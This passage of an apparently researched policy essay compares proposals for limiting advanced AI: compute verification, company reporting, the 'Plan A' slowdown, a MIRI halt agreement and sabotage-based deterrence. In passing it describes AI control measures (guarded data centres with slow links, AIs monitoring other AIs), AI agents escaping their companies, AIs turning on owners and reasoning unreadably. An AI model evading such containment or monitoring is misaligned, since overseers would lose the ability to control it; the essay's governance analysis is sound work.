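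These calculations assume that the hidden project gets better algorithms as quickly as everyone else. If it had to discover them itself, it would be much slower, because it would have only 1.5% of the chips to run its AI researchers and their experiments. If progress is proportional to the number of AI researchers, the nine doublings that take a project with all the chips 17 months would take the hidden project more than 90 years. Even if its speed fell only with the square root of its hardware, it would start out eight times slower. The danger therefore depends heavily on how easily the hidden project can learn from others, through publications, espionage or a government that passes on its own companies' discoveries.

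This is a reason to limit research as well as training, as Scher and colleagues propose. If nobody outside the hidden project is finding better algorithms, it has none to copy. Inspectors could check large experiments with the same methods they use for training runs. Small experiments, and work done mainly in people's heads, would be much harder to check.

The other counterweight is that declared projects improve too. If everybody has the same algorithms, the declared chips can do about 66 times as much as the hidden ones, and their owners can use this advantage for defence. It helps most against a rival that wants to dominate, because domination depends on relative strength. It helps less if the hidden AI escapes control or helps someone make a virus, because the danger depends more on what the hidden chips can do in absolute terms. An agreement that froze the declared projects would give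 up some of the advantage, since only the hidden project would still be improving.

A hidden share of 1.5% may be pessimistic. That would be 60,000 of the chips Nvidia shipped in 2023, whereas Baker and colleagues designed their checks to detect uses of a few thousand. Even so, they doubt that any agreement could hold AI below a fixed level of capability indefinitely. They see verification as a way to monitor the most advanced systems while people prepare defences against capabilities that will later become cheap. Limits on making new chips could extend that period, but would be a considerable burden on everyone who uses chips for harmless purposes.

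### The price of being inspected

Countries seldom agree to limit arms races, even though arms races are expensive for everyone. In 2020 the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman offered an explanation that Harack and colleagues draw on. Inspection has to be close enough to catch cheating, but not so close that it makes the inspected country easier to attack. Sometimes no amount of inspection meets both conditions, and the countries then reach no agreement even if each would prefer one.

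For example, Saddam Hussein kept obstructing United Nations weapons inspectors partly because he feared they would learn how his security services worked and foreign powers would use the information against him. The treaty banning biological weapons has no formal verification system, partly because inspectors would have seen the trade secrets of ordinary biotechnology companies. The great powers accepted the treaty without a verification system because they doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them, but they are unlikely to be as relaxed about secret violations of an agreement on advanced AI.

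AI makes the trade-off worse in one way, because an inspector who copies a model's weights then has the model itself, whereas examining a missile doesn't give the inspector a missile. Armed forces also won't want a rival to know where all their chips are, because the rival could use that information to attack them.

The trade-off would disappear if inspectors could learn the answer to one question and nothing else. Harack and colleagues describe a system meant to come close to this. While a data centre is working, its equipment computes short strings of characters, called *cryptographic commitments*, from the code and data in use. The strings don't reveal the data, but if anyone changed the data later, it would no longer match them. The developer gives the strings to the inspectors and keeps the data. Later, it sends the data in encrypted form to a neutral data centre that both sides built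 and guard together. The computers there confirm that the data matches the strings, run the inspectors' tests, and release only the result, which could be as little as a pass or a fail.

The strings could come from security features in the chips or from separate hardware in the network. Using both would be safer, because a flaw in one would not compromise the other. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) claims that new tools of this kind could make rules on AI credible without exposing the secrets of states or companies.

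The mathematics behind the commitments is well established, but the hardware is the weak point. The UK's AI Security Institute has used related technology in a pilot for confidential safety tests with Anthropic. The pilot is encouraging, but the parties were on good terms, so it is little evidence of how the technology would hold up against a hostile intelligence service. No one can examine the whole of an advanced chip without destroying it, so Chinese inspectors would have to take much about American chips on trust, as would American inspectors with Chinese chips. Simple network devices from older factories seem more promising, because both sides could watch them being made and take samples apart.

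Harack and colleagues suggest keeping military chips in data centres built into shipping containers. Inspectors would examine a container once and seal it. Its owner could then move it anywhere, as long as it kept sending readings to the inspectors. They call this idea highly speculative. They expect verification of AI in weapons to remain limited even after five years of work, so an agreement would probably have to focus on how countries develop AI and leave out much of how their armed forces use it.

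No verification system will give complete certainty. George Shultz, the American secretary of state, testified in 1988 about a treaty on nuclear missiles that "there is no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification", but argued that the treaty's successive layers of checks were enough. How much verification is enough for AI depends, as in Katzke and Futerman's example, on how much each government fears losing control of its own AI systems.

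### What companies would have to report

A government cannot assure another country about research it cannot see, and a company could automate much of its research before any official noticed.

Chan and colleagues want governments to consider having companies send standard reports to officials and independent auditors. To show whether an intelligence explosion is likely, companies would disclose how they divide research spending among people, compute for experiments and compute for AI workers, and how much shortages of compute or data slow them down. To show whether one is starting, they would report the share of research contributions that come from AI and how fast their algorithms are improving. They would also explain how they decide to give AI more of the work, how people supervise the AI, and what has gone wrong.

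Written reports can leave things out, so governments could also require independent experts to test a system before a company uses it internally, or station auditors inside the company. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already keeps resident inspectors at nuclear power plants. METR's staff at Anthropic have a similar role, but only because the company invited them.

Existing laws require much less. California's goes furthest on internal use, requiring large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally and to send the state summaries of their assessments of those risks, normally every three months. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows the Californian law closely but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. In the European Union, most duties for general-purpose models depend on a company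 placing the model on the market, and lawyers disagree about how far they cover a model that never leaves the company.

None of these laws clearly requires a company to report how much of its research is done by AI. Chan and colleagues find that current rules either do not adequately cover the use of AI in internal research or do not specify what companies should measure. If AI's share of the research at a Californian company rose from a quarter to nearly all in three months, the company could send its usual summary without giving either figure. Anthropic publishes such a figure voluntarily, but other companies can choose different measures or none.

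Adding a few numbers to California's quarterly summaries would be an easy improvement, and a federal law could require the same numbers nationwide. Inspectors could compare the number of chips a company gives to its own AI researchers with readings from their own instruments. Research contributions would be harder to check, because companies can disagree for years about what counts as one.

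## What would a complete agreement look like, and does it survive the objections?

Inspectors can only check compliance with rules that governments have agreed on. Governments also have to settle who can change the rules and what happens to a country that breaks them. The two most detailed proposals are very different. *AI 2040: Plan A*, whose release Axios covered in *First look* (July 2026), would let AI advance under joint American and Chinese control. The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, would stop the advance, possibly for decades.

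### Plan A, step by step

The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's group, wrote Plan A as a year-by-year story with technical supplements. The group's announcement, *AI 2040*, presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030 because the two governments step in. A contributor explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the story has the American government make only good decisions, while every other government behaves as it plausibly would, which includes trying to cheat.

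A series of frightening AI releases in the late 2020s convinces the American government that it has lost control of events. It fears that restraining only American companies would let China take the lead, so in 2028 or 2029 the president proposes joint regulation. China accepts because it has similar fears and is losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve its position.

The two governments then take control of the chips. New chips are easier to control, because only a few companies design or make them, all in the United States, China or countries that depend on one of the two. Officials trace existing chips through customer records and look for data centres that use as much electricity as a city. By the plan's estimate, officials could find at least 98.5% of them. All the chips, new and existing, go to licensed data centres, where the other country's auditors can see what they are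 used for. The monitoring equipment would take one to two years to develop. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the first devices would cost less than ten billion dollars in total.

The 98.5% is more believable as a share of the world's chips than as a share of China's. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, is about a third of all the compute in China. Customer records are least reliable for these chips, so a Chinese government that wanted a secret stock could start with them. They would be only about 0.3% of the 200 million H100-equivalents the scenario assumes worldwide in early 2029. But Astral Codex Ten says the American government will know where 98.5% of *China's* chips are, which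 is much harder to achieve.

Once the chips are under inspection, companies have to publish almost everything about their research, including how they design, train and align their models, but not their customers' conversations. Each country still regulates its own companies, but everyone can see what the others are doing. This openness lets other companies and countries catch up. That is one of the plan's aims, because it prevents any single project from building an overwhelming lead.

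The agreement forbids rapid intelligence explosions driven by automated AI research. From the early 2030s, the two countries instead raise a ceiling on capabilities together, at the same rate. Companies may study new algorithms as long as they publish them, but a consortium of governments decides which ones are too dangerous to use. Most of the progress therefore comes from adding chips. The argument for this is that a secret project can copy a published algorithm but not a data centre.

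Life would still change quickly under Plan A. In the story, the economy is growing by about 85% a year by 2032–33, and governments agree to cap growth at 100% a year. By 2036–37, only 8% of Americans have paid work, and everyone receives a share of the proceeds. These numbers are among the most speculative in the plan, but the case for controlling the chips doesn't depend on them.

In the mid-2030s, the countries pause at AI that matches the best human experts. They don't yet trust these systems, so they keep them in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries watch for suspicious behaviour. Under this supervision, huge numbers of these AIs research alignment. If they don't solve it, the pause can continue indefinitely. In the story they succeed. Around 2040, governments give the AIs the final say over matters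 such as nuclear weapons, while people keep control of ordinary policy. The AIs begin an intelligence explosion soon afterwards.

Astral Codex Ten gives several reasons for not planning a longer delay. Arms control agreements tend to collapse. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, did so in 2026. A country using the missing 1.5% of chips might reach its own intelligence explosion after somewhat more than a decade. Better algorithms would eventually bring dangerous AI within reach of a university's hardware, and inspectors could not watch every university.

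The last part of the plan covers what happens if the agreement fails. The United States puts its new data centres in Mongolia and China puts its new ones in Canada, where the rival can destroy them without attacking the owner's territory. The chips also stop working unless they keep receiving an encrypted "continue" message from the other country. If one side cheats, both lose the hardware they have added since the deal and return to roughly what they had before. The plan's name for this is *mutually assured compute destruction*.

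### The MIRI agreement

Scher and colleagues would forbid any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, while smaller ones would need neither. The limit is well below the frontier. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so it would have been illegal.

The agreement would bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each performs at most about 10^15 operations a second in the number format commonly used for training. At half that speed, 16 of them would reach the lower threshold in two weeks and the upper one in about four years. A small laboratory could therefore break the monitoring rule fairly easily but would struggle to break the ban.

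Limits on compute would not stay effective for long by themselves. At the rates of algorithmic progress discussed earlier, an unmonitored run of 10^22 FLOP would match one of today's 10^24 runs in roughly two and a half to four years. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of normal progress.

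This is why the agreement also bans research that leads towards superintelligence or would make cheating harder to detect. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They want a narrow ban, with exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars, and they think at most tens of thousands of people have the skills it would cover. Inspectors would interview those people, protect whistleblowers, and check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods.

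An executive council would govern the agreement. The United States and China would be its first members, and other powerful countries could join later. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and inspections. A small council should make the agreement easier to change quickly, but it would also leave most of the countries bound by the rules without a vote on them, at least at first.

Scher and colleagues want the rules to apply everywhere. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pact between the United States and China alone would gain perhaps a couple of years. Countries that stayed outside the agreement would face controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. Anyone who tried to build superintelligence would face diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and then action to disrupt the project.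 Leaving the agreement would not exempt a government, because the coalition would treat an open attempt the same way wherever it took place.

The halt would end when superintelligence no longer looked catastrophically dangerous. Suggested conditions include a years-long record of solving alignment problems, wide agreement that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious project that the whole world could monitor. Scher and colleagues concede that the agreement might not last that long. Leaders could have to weigh the risk that a hidden project will build superintelligence first against the risk of leaving the agreement and building it themselves.

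The draft has also become outdated since November 2025. It assumes that the halt comes before AI can do much of the work of AI research, and it lets people keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues write that if a model can already automate a good part of that work, governments must control its use as well as its training. AI already does about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development, so an agreement signed now would probably need the more intrusive controls that the draft tries to avoid.

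| | Plan A | MIRI agreement |
|---|---|---|
| What slows down | Mainly algorithms and automated research, while hardware keeps growing | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence |
| Who decides | National regulators, with bargaining between governments | A council that starts with the United States and China |
| What the parties share | Almost all AI research, with the whole world | Mainly evidence of compliance, such as where chips are |
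| Response to cheating | Both sides lose the data centres built since the deal | Sanctions, then disruption of the project |
| Planned end | Superintelligence in about 2040, or later if alignment takes longer | When superintelligence looks safe, perhaps after decades |

### Who decides what to ban?

Plan A describes in detail how governments would see what everyone's chips are doing, but says little about how they would agree on what to forbid. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* makes this its main complaint and quotes an episode from the scenario. In 2031 a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to learn on the job. American regulators are alarmed because a model that keeps learning could pick up abilities that nobody has tested, but Chinese regulators think the method is fine. The American president phones Xi, they threaten and shout at each other, and Xi finally agrees to ban it if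 the United States does too.

The essay objects that agreements are supposed to replace this kind of contest with procedures. Without them, a government that loses an argument can only give in or begin destroying data centres, and few governments would sign such an agreement. The essay suggests that a tie-breaking rule is missing because any rule that suited Washington would tend not to suit Beijing.

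Kokotajlo replied that his group had debated how much structure to impose and would gladly adopt a better structure. He also argued that openness and the threat of destruction would improve on the present situation even if governments had to improvise in each dispute. That may well be true, but it doesn't answer the critic's point that the missing procedure makes governments less likely to sign.

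In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo compared the plan to American and Soviet cooperation in the Second World War. Hundreds of officials would be in constant contact, planning together while still spying on each other. This is a reasonable picture of how governments could handle technical details. But the wartime allies had a common enemy, and they began to fall out as its defeat approached. Governments that disagreed about how dangerous AI was would not even have a common enemy.

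The MIRI agreement depends less on settling such disputes because its default is a ban, which remains unless the council agrees on an exception. Plan A needs a new decision every time companies want to raise the ceiling, but it could borrow the same default and forbid any new training method until both countries approved it. In the 2031 episode, the American objection would then have been enough to keep the method banned. Either government could abuse its veto to extract unrelated concessions, but it would be threatening a delay rather than the destruction of an economy.

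### Would Washington give up its lead, and would Beijing accept second place?

Under Plan A, the United States would lose much of its advantage. In the scenario, its share of the world's compute falls from 80% before the deal to 35% by 2040, while China's rises from 8% to 20%. Publishing the research also erases the American lead in algorithms. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson worries that if the deal collapsed, China could win the race that followed, which could produce a single global dictator. He still thinks the plan lowers the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it raises the risk of Chinese dominance.

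Beijing may not see a need for the deal either. *Is it Actually a Deal?* puts the American lead at perhaps eight months and points out that China is ahead in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and many other industries. A confident, rising country may not believe that it needs one of the most invasive agreements in history to avoid defeat, even if it does need one.

Kokotajlo accepted that this would weaken his case for why China would sign. He added that if China did catch up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal, since the side falling behind usually does. But both governments must be willing to sign at the same time. The best time for an agreement would be when each thought it might lose, and that period could be short.

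The leader's strongest motive is probably fear of its own AI. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox published, Kokotajlo said that nuclear weapons are very unlikely to turn on their owner and are of little use to a president who wants to become a dictator. Superintelligence could turn on its owner or help a president take power, so Americans have reasons unrelated to China to want a deal. Scher and colleagues also rely on this fear. They list the loss of the American technological lead as a drawback of their agreement, but argue that even a 10% chance of extinction should be enough to justify it, which will persuade only a government that accepts that the risk is that high.

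The two designs therefore require different sacrifices. Under Plan A, the United States gives up its lead but still gets ever more capable AI and enormous economic growth. The MIRI agreement doesn't help China catch up, but it requires both countries to give up most of what they hoped to gain from better AI. A Chinese government that mainly wants equal status should prefer Plan A. An American government that is frightened of AI but doesn't want to strengthen China might prefer the MIRI agreement.

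### What if someone finds a method that needs few chips?

Both agreements rely on counting chips, so a much more efficient way to build AI could defeat them. In an online discussion of Plan A hosted by the AI Futures Project, one reader thought researchers would probably find such a method if they could keep exchanging ideas freely. He wanted governments to restrict the publication of AI research, as the United States has restricted publication about military radar since the Second World War. Plan A does almost the opposite by requiring publication.

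Kokotajlo answered that restrictions on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks and the companies' safety claims, though he was open to them if governments were willing and could limit the harm. The plan does try to slow the search for better algorithms. Another participant pointed out that under the reader's alternative, if only American and Chinese officials knew about an extremely efficient method, each government could use it without the other finding out. The deal would then depend on both being too frightened to try.

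How worrying this is depends on how much algorithmic progress needs large experiments. One participant in the discussion thought about 90% of it does, in which case inspectors would have advance warning of most of it. The long search for AI modelled more closely on the brain has also produced nothing that rivals today's methods on modest hardware. This is decent evidence that such a method is hard to find, but it is weaker evidence of what billions of AI researchers might find working under Plan A in the 2030s.

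The MIRI agreement does more to address the danger, but it requires a ban on research. Some danger would remain, since inspectors could hardly detect a few people with an idea and sixteen chips. But the ban would greatly reduce the number of people looking for such ideas, and it would stop others from publishing research that a hidden project could use.

### Who would watch everyone's conversations?

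Inspectors who can read what a data centre is doing may also be able to read what its users write. *Is it Actually a Deal?* describes three tiers of privacy in Plan A. At most 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide could serve customers with a full guarantee that nobody stores their conversations. Another 100 million could offer a partial guarantee, and up to 100 billion would offer none. The full guarantee would cover about a millionth of the total. The plan also bans more advanced open-weight models, so people could not keep their conversations private by running a good model at home. If nearly all business, engineering and politics went through AI, a government with access to those conversations could watch almost all of it.

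Kokotajlo replied that the alternatives are worse, because fewer companies and countries would control AI and the public would know less about how they trained it. He also said that the plan would still work without the ban on open-weight models and with much more private use. Governments should write these substantial concessions into the agreement, because they would remove some of the plan's most alarming features without weakening it much.

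Another critic in the same discussion doubted that any such promise would survive, because for every plan that protects the public, there is a nearly identical one in which the governments carrying it out keep more power for themselves. If the United States and China can agree on the first plan, they can also agree on the second. China, for instance, has no obvious reason to insist on privacy for any company's customers. Inspection equipment that reveals only whether a data centre obeyed the rules could help, since it would not give governments the customers' conversations, but neither government is certain to choose it.

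The MIRI agreement exposes people to some of the same abuse, since it tracks researchers, gathers chips in monitored places and gives two governments control of the council. Scher and colleagues argue that without an agreement, between one and ten people might end up controlling superintelligence. They propose narrow legal powers, transparency and oversight by several countries. The comparison favours an agreement if superintelligence is close, but if it isn't, the surveillance would harm people to prevent a danger that doesn't exist.

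The charge of duopoly is harder to dismiss for the MIRI agreement than for Plan A. Plan A lets companies in many countries reach the frontier and gives countries other than the United States and China 45% of the world's compute by 2040. But Astral Codex Ten describes those countries as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers", which suggests that they would have the hardware but little say.

### What would a broken deal leave behind?

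A failed agreement could leave the world in more danger than no agreement. Under Plan A, hardware keeps growing while governments hold software back, which Davidson compares to building up dry tinder. Compute grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and another hundredfold by 2040. Plan A estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the deal collapsed in 2033, an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would be 25 times faster and take about two weeks. If it collapsed in 2040, the same explosion would be about 600 times faster and take less than a day.

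The last figure is hard to take literally because it applies one ratio across a ten-thousandfold increase in hardware, and if each generation of AI takes some minimum time to build, more chips eventually stop helping. But two weeks would be bad enough. A cheat would also have a library of banned algorithms ready to use, since companies would have published them. The plan itself estimates about an even chance that the deal would dissolve or seriously weaken before 2040.

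How much this matters depends on how dangerous the world would be without a deal. If an intelligence explosion were already 99% likely to kill everyone, a faster one could hardly make things worse. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion, the extra hardware could create a new danger.

Plan A's answer is the threat to destroy data centres, but Davidson doubts that it would work. An intelligence explosion could be over within days, so the other side would have to detect a violation sooner, even though the cheat could have millions of expert AIs looking for flaws in the monitoring. It would then have to destroy the hardware before the cheat could defend it or copy its best models elsewhere. Davidson's greatest doubt is whether a government would carry out the threat.

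A country refrains from a nuclear attack because it expects one in return. The same reasoning would discourage China from destroying American data centres after an American violation, because China would lose its own. China's compute would also fall from more than half of America's to a tenth. A country that cheated could soon rebuild if its chip factories and robots were intact, so the two sides would have to destroy those as well, which by then could mean most of the physical economy.

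*Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that radar can show whether a missile is on its way, but experts might argue for weeks about whether a rival had started an intelligence explosion. A government could also use the threat for other purposes. If China depended less on AI than the United States did, it might gain from destroying everyone's data centres even if nobody had cheated.

Davidson suggests that highly reliable AI systems could carry out the destruction without waiting for human approval. This would make the threat more believable, but one false alarm could then ruin both economies. People would also have to trust AI with an enormous decision years before it is considered trustworthy enough, under the plan, to control nuclear weapons.

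His other suggestion is better. Governments could restrict the building of chips and data centres first, and let capabilities rise slowly through software. If the deal failed, there would be much less hardware to misuse. The drawbacks are that better algorithms could leak to hidden projects, and that a smaller but more efficient model might reason in a form people can't read. But governments could add chips later if they changed their minds, while destroying trillions of dollars' worth of them would be very hard. One participant in the AI Futures Project's discussion favours a similar version and thinks it could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

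The MIRI agreement also leaves in place hardware that might let a country build superintelligence quickly if it broke out. Existing chips could keep running, and new ones could be added under inspection. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a country that cheated might need a decade or more to rebuild. They kept the hardware so that people could go on using today's AI. Because the agreement bans research, a country that cheated would at least not have years of unused discoveries to draw on.

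### How likely is either agreement?

Plan A puts the chance that it, or something like it, happens at 5–20%. Even if governments adopt it, Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe. 80,000 Hours quotes him comparing that risk to Russian roulette. Together, these figures imply a 4–17% chance that governments adopt the plan and avoid a catastrophe. They are personal judgements, but even people who spent a year on the plan don't rate its chances higher.

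Kokotajlo has also changed his views since the plan came out. Lawfare reports in its introduction to an interview with him that he had already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan, but it doesn't give the new figure. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. Much of China's progress builds on American work, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. This way, the United States would not need China's consent before acting.

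Plan A assumes that by 2028 American politicians will see AI as the AI Futures Project's forecasters do, as a race to superintelligence that they can only manage together with China. A reader of the project's announcement thought that a frightened government might take over the AI companies instead, since voters dislike them and politicians like simple answers. A takeover would make the companies easier to control and would not rule out an agreement with China. But it would also put the most powerful AI directly in the hands of one government, which Plan A is meant to prevent.

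Scher and colleagues do not estimate how likely their proposal is to be adopted. They write that the political will for it does not exist, and that as of mid-2025 neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt. They therefore suggest working towards an agreement in stages, beginning with transparency and small steps to build confidence. Kokotajlo's list of early measures includes chip tracking, protection for whistleblowers, and a rule that companies use perhaps 80% of their compute to serve customers and only 20% for research. Both a slowdown and a halt would need chip tracking and whistleblower protection, so a government could start on those before deciding which it wanted.

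## Could deterrence or one leader's restraint replace agreement?

Plan A and the MIRI agreement both need more political will than either government has shown, so several strategists have looked for forms of restraint that don't need a signed deal. Rivals could threaten to sabotage any AI project that went too far. One country could build up a long lead and use part of it to work on safety. Or developers could merge, which would leave fewer competitors to restrain.

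### The threat of sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues call their version of the threat *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which either superpower could have answered a nuclear attack with an equally devastating one. They reason that a country racing to superintelligence endangers its rivals, because it can dominate them if it keeps control of the AI, and everyone may die if it loses control. Rivals will therefore disable the project before it gets that far, and a government that expects this has little reason to start.

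The activity they most want to deter is an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI does all of the AI research by itself. Their example is 10,000 copies of a system that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Other states would respond in steps, each more serious than the last:

- Espionage, such as reading developers' messages and breaking into their phones.
- Covert sabotage, such as stealing model weights, spoiling training runs or making chips fail more often.
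- Open cyberattacks that delete code or shut down data centres and their power plants.
- Physical attacks on the same targets.
- Wider hostilities, including threats against things that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues claim that MAIM is already the default. No defence can currently protect a data centre above ground from hypersonic missiles. Burying one would take three to five times as long as normal construction and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and rivals could sabotage it before it was finished. On this view, no treaty is necessary as long as both governments recognise how vulnerable they are.

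Keeping the standoff stable would also require governments to explain their escalation ladders to each other, build data centres far from cities and open them to some inspection. They would have to agree not to fortify the data centres, much as the superpowers agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. These measures would require a good deal of agreement, although the strategy is supposed to work without it.

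Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, splits the prediction into three claims and gives each a rough probability. He sees a 70% chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If it does, he sees a 60% chance that it will attack hard enough to delay American AI by at least six months. If that happens too, he sees a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about 25%, which makes deterrence a serious possibility but too unlikely to rely on.

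### Could a rival see the line being crossed?

Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI progress has no moment as unmistakable as a nuclear launch, so a country can advance in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. For example, AI's share of the research at Anthropic rose steeply in 2026, but no single percentage-point increase was an obvious cause for alarm in Beijing. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) adds that full automation is about the latest point at which anyone could draw a red line, because the step from there to a decisive weapon may be very short.

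Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that in most forecasts a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to act. The 17-month timetable discussed earlier supports them, but only if the rival decides early. Software efficiency would double less than once if a government spent the first three months weighing the evidence, but about four times if it was still doing so during the last three.

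They also argue that the line doesn't have to be exact. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. That is a fair point about vague thresholds, but everyone can tell when a power grid has failed. A software-driven explosion could run on chips the developer already had and electricity it was already buying, in which case a satellite would show nothing new.

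*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits, mainly objects that governments cannot reliably observe a rival's progress. They can count chips and data centres, but new algorithms may matter just as much and are harder to detect. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025. A government with poor information might sabotage a harmless cloud-computing project or miss a dangerous one. Because missing a dangerous project could be fatal, the government has a reason to attack on weak evidence. Its rival knows this and may strike first.

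Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage will push rivals into accepting them. MIRI notes that this is circular, because a government can't credibly threaten to punish activity it can't see, and it won't be able to see that activity until the threat has persuaded rivals to accept inspections.

For now, spying can fill some of the gap because security at most AI companies is weak. But *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that the right level of security is narrow, since it must keep out terrorists and criminals while still letting rival governments spy and interfere. Since the attack on Hugging Face, the companies have had strong reasons to tighten security, if only to stop their own AI agents from getting out. Improvements that also shut out foreign spies would weaken deterrence.

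### Would sabotage stop a project or start a war?

MIRI expects sabotage to delay a project but not defeat it. Developers watch training closely and can go back to a copy they saved before the damage. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. If an attack destroyed 11% of a developer's chips, and progress were proportional to the number of automated researchers, the 17 months would become 19. A large training run is a relatively easy target, but automated researchers are harder to stop because a developer can run copies of a finished model at many sites.

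Delay may not be enough to deter anyone. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, object that a country that halts its project pays about the same price as one whose project a rival destroys. Either way, it loses the project. Suppose that winning is worth V more than stopping, that sabotage succeeds with probability q, and that a successful attack costs the victim D on top of the lost project. Racing is then the worse choice only if

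qD > (1 − q)V

If D is zero, only sabotage that is certain to succeed will deter a racer. If sabotage works 80% of the time, D has to be more than a quarter of V, and if it works half the time, D has to be more than V. When the prize is world dominance, a D that large looks like war. MIRI also concludes that to deter a determined racer, rivals would probably have to threaten the country as well as its AI.

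Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a racer who ignores it. Protecting a project takes money and time away from research, and a government that continues after repeated warnings reveals its intentions. Some tabletop exercises support the modest version of this claim. In games that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese players commonly sabotaged each other in secret, and both kept going more slowly. However, sabotage is likely to slow safety research too.

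The threat of retaliation can deter a state from carrying out its threat of sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney point out that in 2018 an American policy review said the United States might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Rehman and colleagues fear a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side studies the other's projects with near-paranoia. Mazarr adds in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM makes striking first the policy, whereas peace in the Cold War depended on neither side being able to gain from doing so.

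Hendrycks and Khoja think the critics are blaming MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would bring. They have a point, since a frightened government could attack without a doctrine. But a doctrine comes with targets already chosen and forces already prepared, so a government could act on a false alarm more quickly. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash examine what makes preventive wars likely and rate the risk far lower than Hendrycks does. An understanding between the United States and China would not restrain Russia, which Delaney notes may have more reason to attack than China because it can't compete in AI by other means.

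*Against Racing to AGI* argues that mutual deterrence is promising because it would slow both sides down. The paper also warns that if projects became very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, only missiles would be left, without the milder steps that give both sides time to back down.

### Resilience, and what the argument depends on

Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI, and wants American systems to be tough enough to survive if the promise fails. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise want to discourage conflict through resilience without slowing American progress. In practice this is nearly the opposite of MAIM, because Mazarr wants to disperse, hide and protect the data centres that Hendrycks wants to keep exposed.

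They disagree mainly because they expect different take-offs. Mazarr thinks superintelligence will arrive through many small steps, at different times in different fields, so no one will gain total dominance at a single moment. If he is right, threatening war over AI is reckless and unnecessary. If a local take-off did happen, resilience would keep a country's own data centres running but would not stop its rival's lead from growing. Hidden and scattered chips would also be much harder for treaty inspectors to count.

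A local take-off gives rivals a motive for sabotage, but it can also leave them no opportunity to carry it out. As Delaney explains, China might not notice a very fast take-off in time, and might not feel threatened enough by a very slow one. Deterrence is most likely to work when a lead grows over months or a few years and outsiders can see it happening.

Hendrycks and colleagues hope the standoff will lead to verification and eventually to a slow recursion that several countries supervise, with a negotiated share of the benefits for each. They don't want the standoff to last for decades. MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering many chips in one place, because outsiders can see those activities. A threat to enforce such a line would closely resemble the last resort in MIRI's draft agreement. Deterrence therefore looks more promising as a way to enforce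 a deal than as a replacement for one. Chan and colleagues want governments to clarify whether and how they would deter others from scaling up automated research. No such warning appears in public accounts of the 2026 meetings between Trump and Xi.

### Getting ahead in order to slow down

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for American primacy in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He thought a treaty would be too unstable in a close race, because a country that broke the treaty could quickly get far ahead. He argued that with a healthy lead, the US could use some of that lead to work on safety at the critical time. Amodei made a similar proposal that year in *Machines of Loving Grace*. Under his proposal, a coalition of democracies would gain an advantage, perhaps only a temporary one, partly by keeping chips from its adversaries. It would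 share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it, until even its opponents were better off joining than competing.

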